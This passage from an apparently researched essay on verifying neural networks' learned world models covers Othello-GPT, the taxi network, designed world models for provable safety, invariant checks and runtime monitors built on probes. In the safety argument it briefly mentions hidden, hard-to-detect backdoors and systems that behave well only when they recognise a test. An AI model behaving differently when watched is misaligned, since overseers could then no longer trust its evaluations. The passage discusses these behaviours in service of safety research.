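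Both methods begin with networks that already resemble simulators. A recurrent network computes each vector from the previous one and the next input, so researchers can isolate its update rule. Othello-GPT has no separate update rule, only thousands of small rules in its neurons, and Michaud and colleagues leave transformers to future work. One could still test whether a transformer accepts a sequence, but L* has to discover states one at a time, and the taxi rides alone have about 21 million. Othello has far more. The closest anyone has come to extracting a simulator from the taxi network is a reconstructed map of Manhattan with many wrong streets.

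An exact extraction would also copy the network's mistakes. This helps an inspector predict what the network will do, since a correct simulator wouldn't accept "25.net". But anyone who wants to know what will really happen needs the correct rules.

### The case for designing the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that critical AI systems need a world model that can support a guarantee, and they compare these systems to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. They argue that testing can't provide such a guarantee because someone could hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect, or a system might behave well only when it recognises a test. Powerful AI systems may also create situations that no test covered.

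The guarantee could be a proof that the system never violates its safety specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should allow for more outcomes than will actually occur. Developers who are unsure which model is right can use several, or a probability distribution over them.

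A network read through probes doesn't meet this standard, because the evidence for its accuracy comes from tests. But Dalrymple and colleagues count interpretability among the ways to get stronger bounds from experiments. Extraction could contribute more directly by turning what a network has learned into a program that people can prove things about. Michaud and colleagues name provably safe AI as their long-term goal, and Max Tegmark is an author of both papers.

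One reply is that writing down a model of the real world may be harder than reading one that a network has learned. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" and "causation" are difficult to formalise. Yang calls hand-coded simulators brittle and wants to learn simulators from records of real interactions.

This supports only half of the reply. Yang recommends training a separate simulator, but that simulator is no easier to read than other networks, and it may not be reliable. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) reports that current models that generate realistic video often break physical laws, for instance by showing a glass that shatters before anything hits it. And the best readings of learned world models come from games whose rules fit on a page, so nobody needed to get the rules from a network.

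A designed model can also be much simpler than reality if it errs on the side of caution. Designers of a self-driving car could assume that any driver nearby may brake as hard as the tyres allow at any moment, so nobody has to predict what drivers will do. But a car that must be safe under every such assumption may hardly move in heavy traffic. The case for learned models is strongest where a cautious model would rule out nearly everything useful.

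### Tests that need the answer

The strict tests of a learned world model depend on the true rules. Researchers can therefore run them where a simulator already exists, but not where they want a substitute for one. The tests differ in how much they require:

| Test | What the researcher has to know |
|---|---|
| Training a probe | the true state in a sample of cases |
| Compression | pairs of histories that lead to the same state |
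| Distinction | which continuations are valid from each of two states |
| Scoring an edit | which actions are valid in the edited state |
| Searching for invalid moves | which actions are valid in every state the search reaches |

Generated code has the same problem. Aguilar Martín checked his simulators against the true game, and couldn't have known they were wrong without it. But someone who knows the domain can read the code and notice a missing rule.

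### Checks that need only part of the rules

The compression test does not need a full set of rules if the researcher already knows that certain histories are equivalent. For example, "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru" describes the same situation in either order, so a model should continue both versions the same way. The order also makes no difference when someone puts a cup and a plate on a table. A researcher can write thousands of such pairs without a simulator.

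Invariants are facts that hold in every state. In chess, each side has exactly one king, and the number of pieces never grows. Chen and Zhu suggest similar limits for medicine, such as possible ranges for blood pressure and known effects of drugs. Chen and Zhu would also reject a prediction that a tumour shrinks without treatment. Doctors have documented rare cases of this, so even a sensible limit can rule out something that happens.

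Passing such checks doesn't make a model correct. A chess model in which bishops move like rooks would still pass checks that both kings remain on the board and that no piece is added. In the experiments in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, every program that a small language model wrote satisfied the declared invariants, but none got all the rules right.

Lehrach and colleagues tried a check for games in which the simulator's author never sees the hidden cards. A generated function guesses a hidden history from a player's observations, and the simulator must reproduce those observations when it replays that history. For Bargaining, the code passed this check on all the training records but on only 67% of new ones. Even a perfect score would not show that the rules are correct, because wrong rules could also fit the observations.

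### Methods tested where the rules are known

Researchers can also test a method in a domain with known rules and then apply it elsewhere. From work on board games, they have already learned to look for the board in a network's middle layers and to label discs by owner. But a good score on one network is weak evidence that the method will work on the next. Aguilar Martín found that random tests exposed every faulty simulator on small games with complete rules, but the tests stopped working once the game had a rare but decisive rule. A useful practice domain would need the same difficulties as the real one, including rare events and long histories.

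In another of his games, a faulty function for guessing hidden states passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games but then lost every real game. When he replaced one random game with a game played by a trusted planner, four checks failed, revealing the fault. A few records of expert behaviour could therefore be more useful for testing than a large random sample. But he could trust the planner because it had the true rules.

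How much a developer can check also depends on the domain. Chu and colleagues note that people can often verify a prediction about a physical system by calculation or with a simulator. In scientific research, people only partly understand the mechanisms and usually have to run an experiment to check a prediction.

### A partial simulator that runs alongside

A simulator with only some of the rules might still catch errors while the system runs, though researchers don't seem to have tried this with probes yet. In chess, for example, the simulator could include only the rule that a move empties one square and puts the same piece on another.

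1. Read the board with probes before the move.

2. Apply the partial rule. For bishop f1 to b5, it predicts an empty f1 and a bishop on b5.

3. Let the network process the move, and read the board again.

4. Compare the squares that the rule covers, and stop the system or ask a person if they differ.

Misread squares would cause false alarms. If probes read each square correctly 99.6% of the time and their errors were independent, about 40% of comparisons between two whole boards would involve at least one misread square (1 − 0.996¹²⁸). Comparing only f1 and b5 before and after the move would reduce this to 1.6%, but would miss any damage elsewhere on the board. A whole-board comparison would also raise a false alarm when a player castles, because the partial rule doesn't mention the rook.

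The value of a partial rule depends on the game. In chess, this one predicts the whole board after most moves. In Othello, a similar rule could predict where the new disc goes and that no disc disappears, but not which discs flip, and the network is most likely to get the flips wrong.

A partial simulator could also correct the network's state. In the taxi experiment, telling the network which intersection it was really at after every move made it more coherent, though many failures remained. A real taxi could get its location from satellite navigation, without a simulator of the city.

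Comparing states doesn't check the system's choices. The attacked chess networks often made illegal moves even when their internal representations of the board were not clearly wrong, and a monitor can catch such moves only if it can determine which moves are legal.
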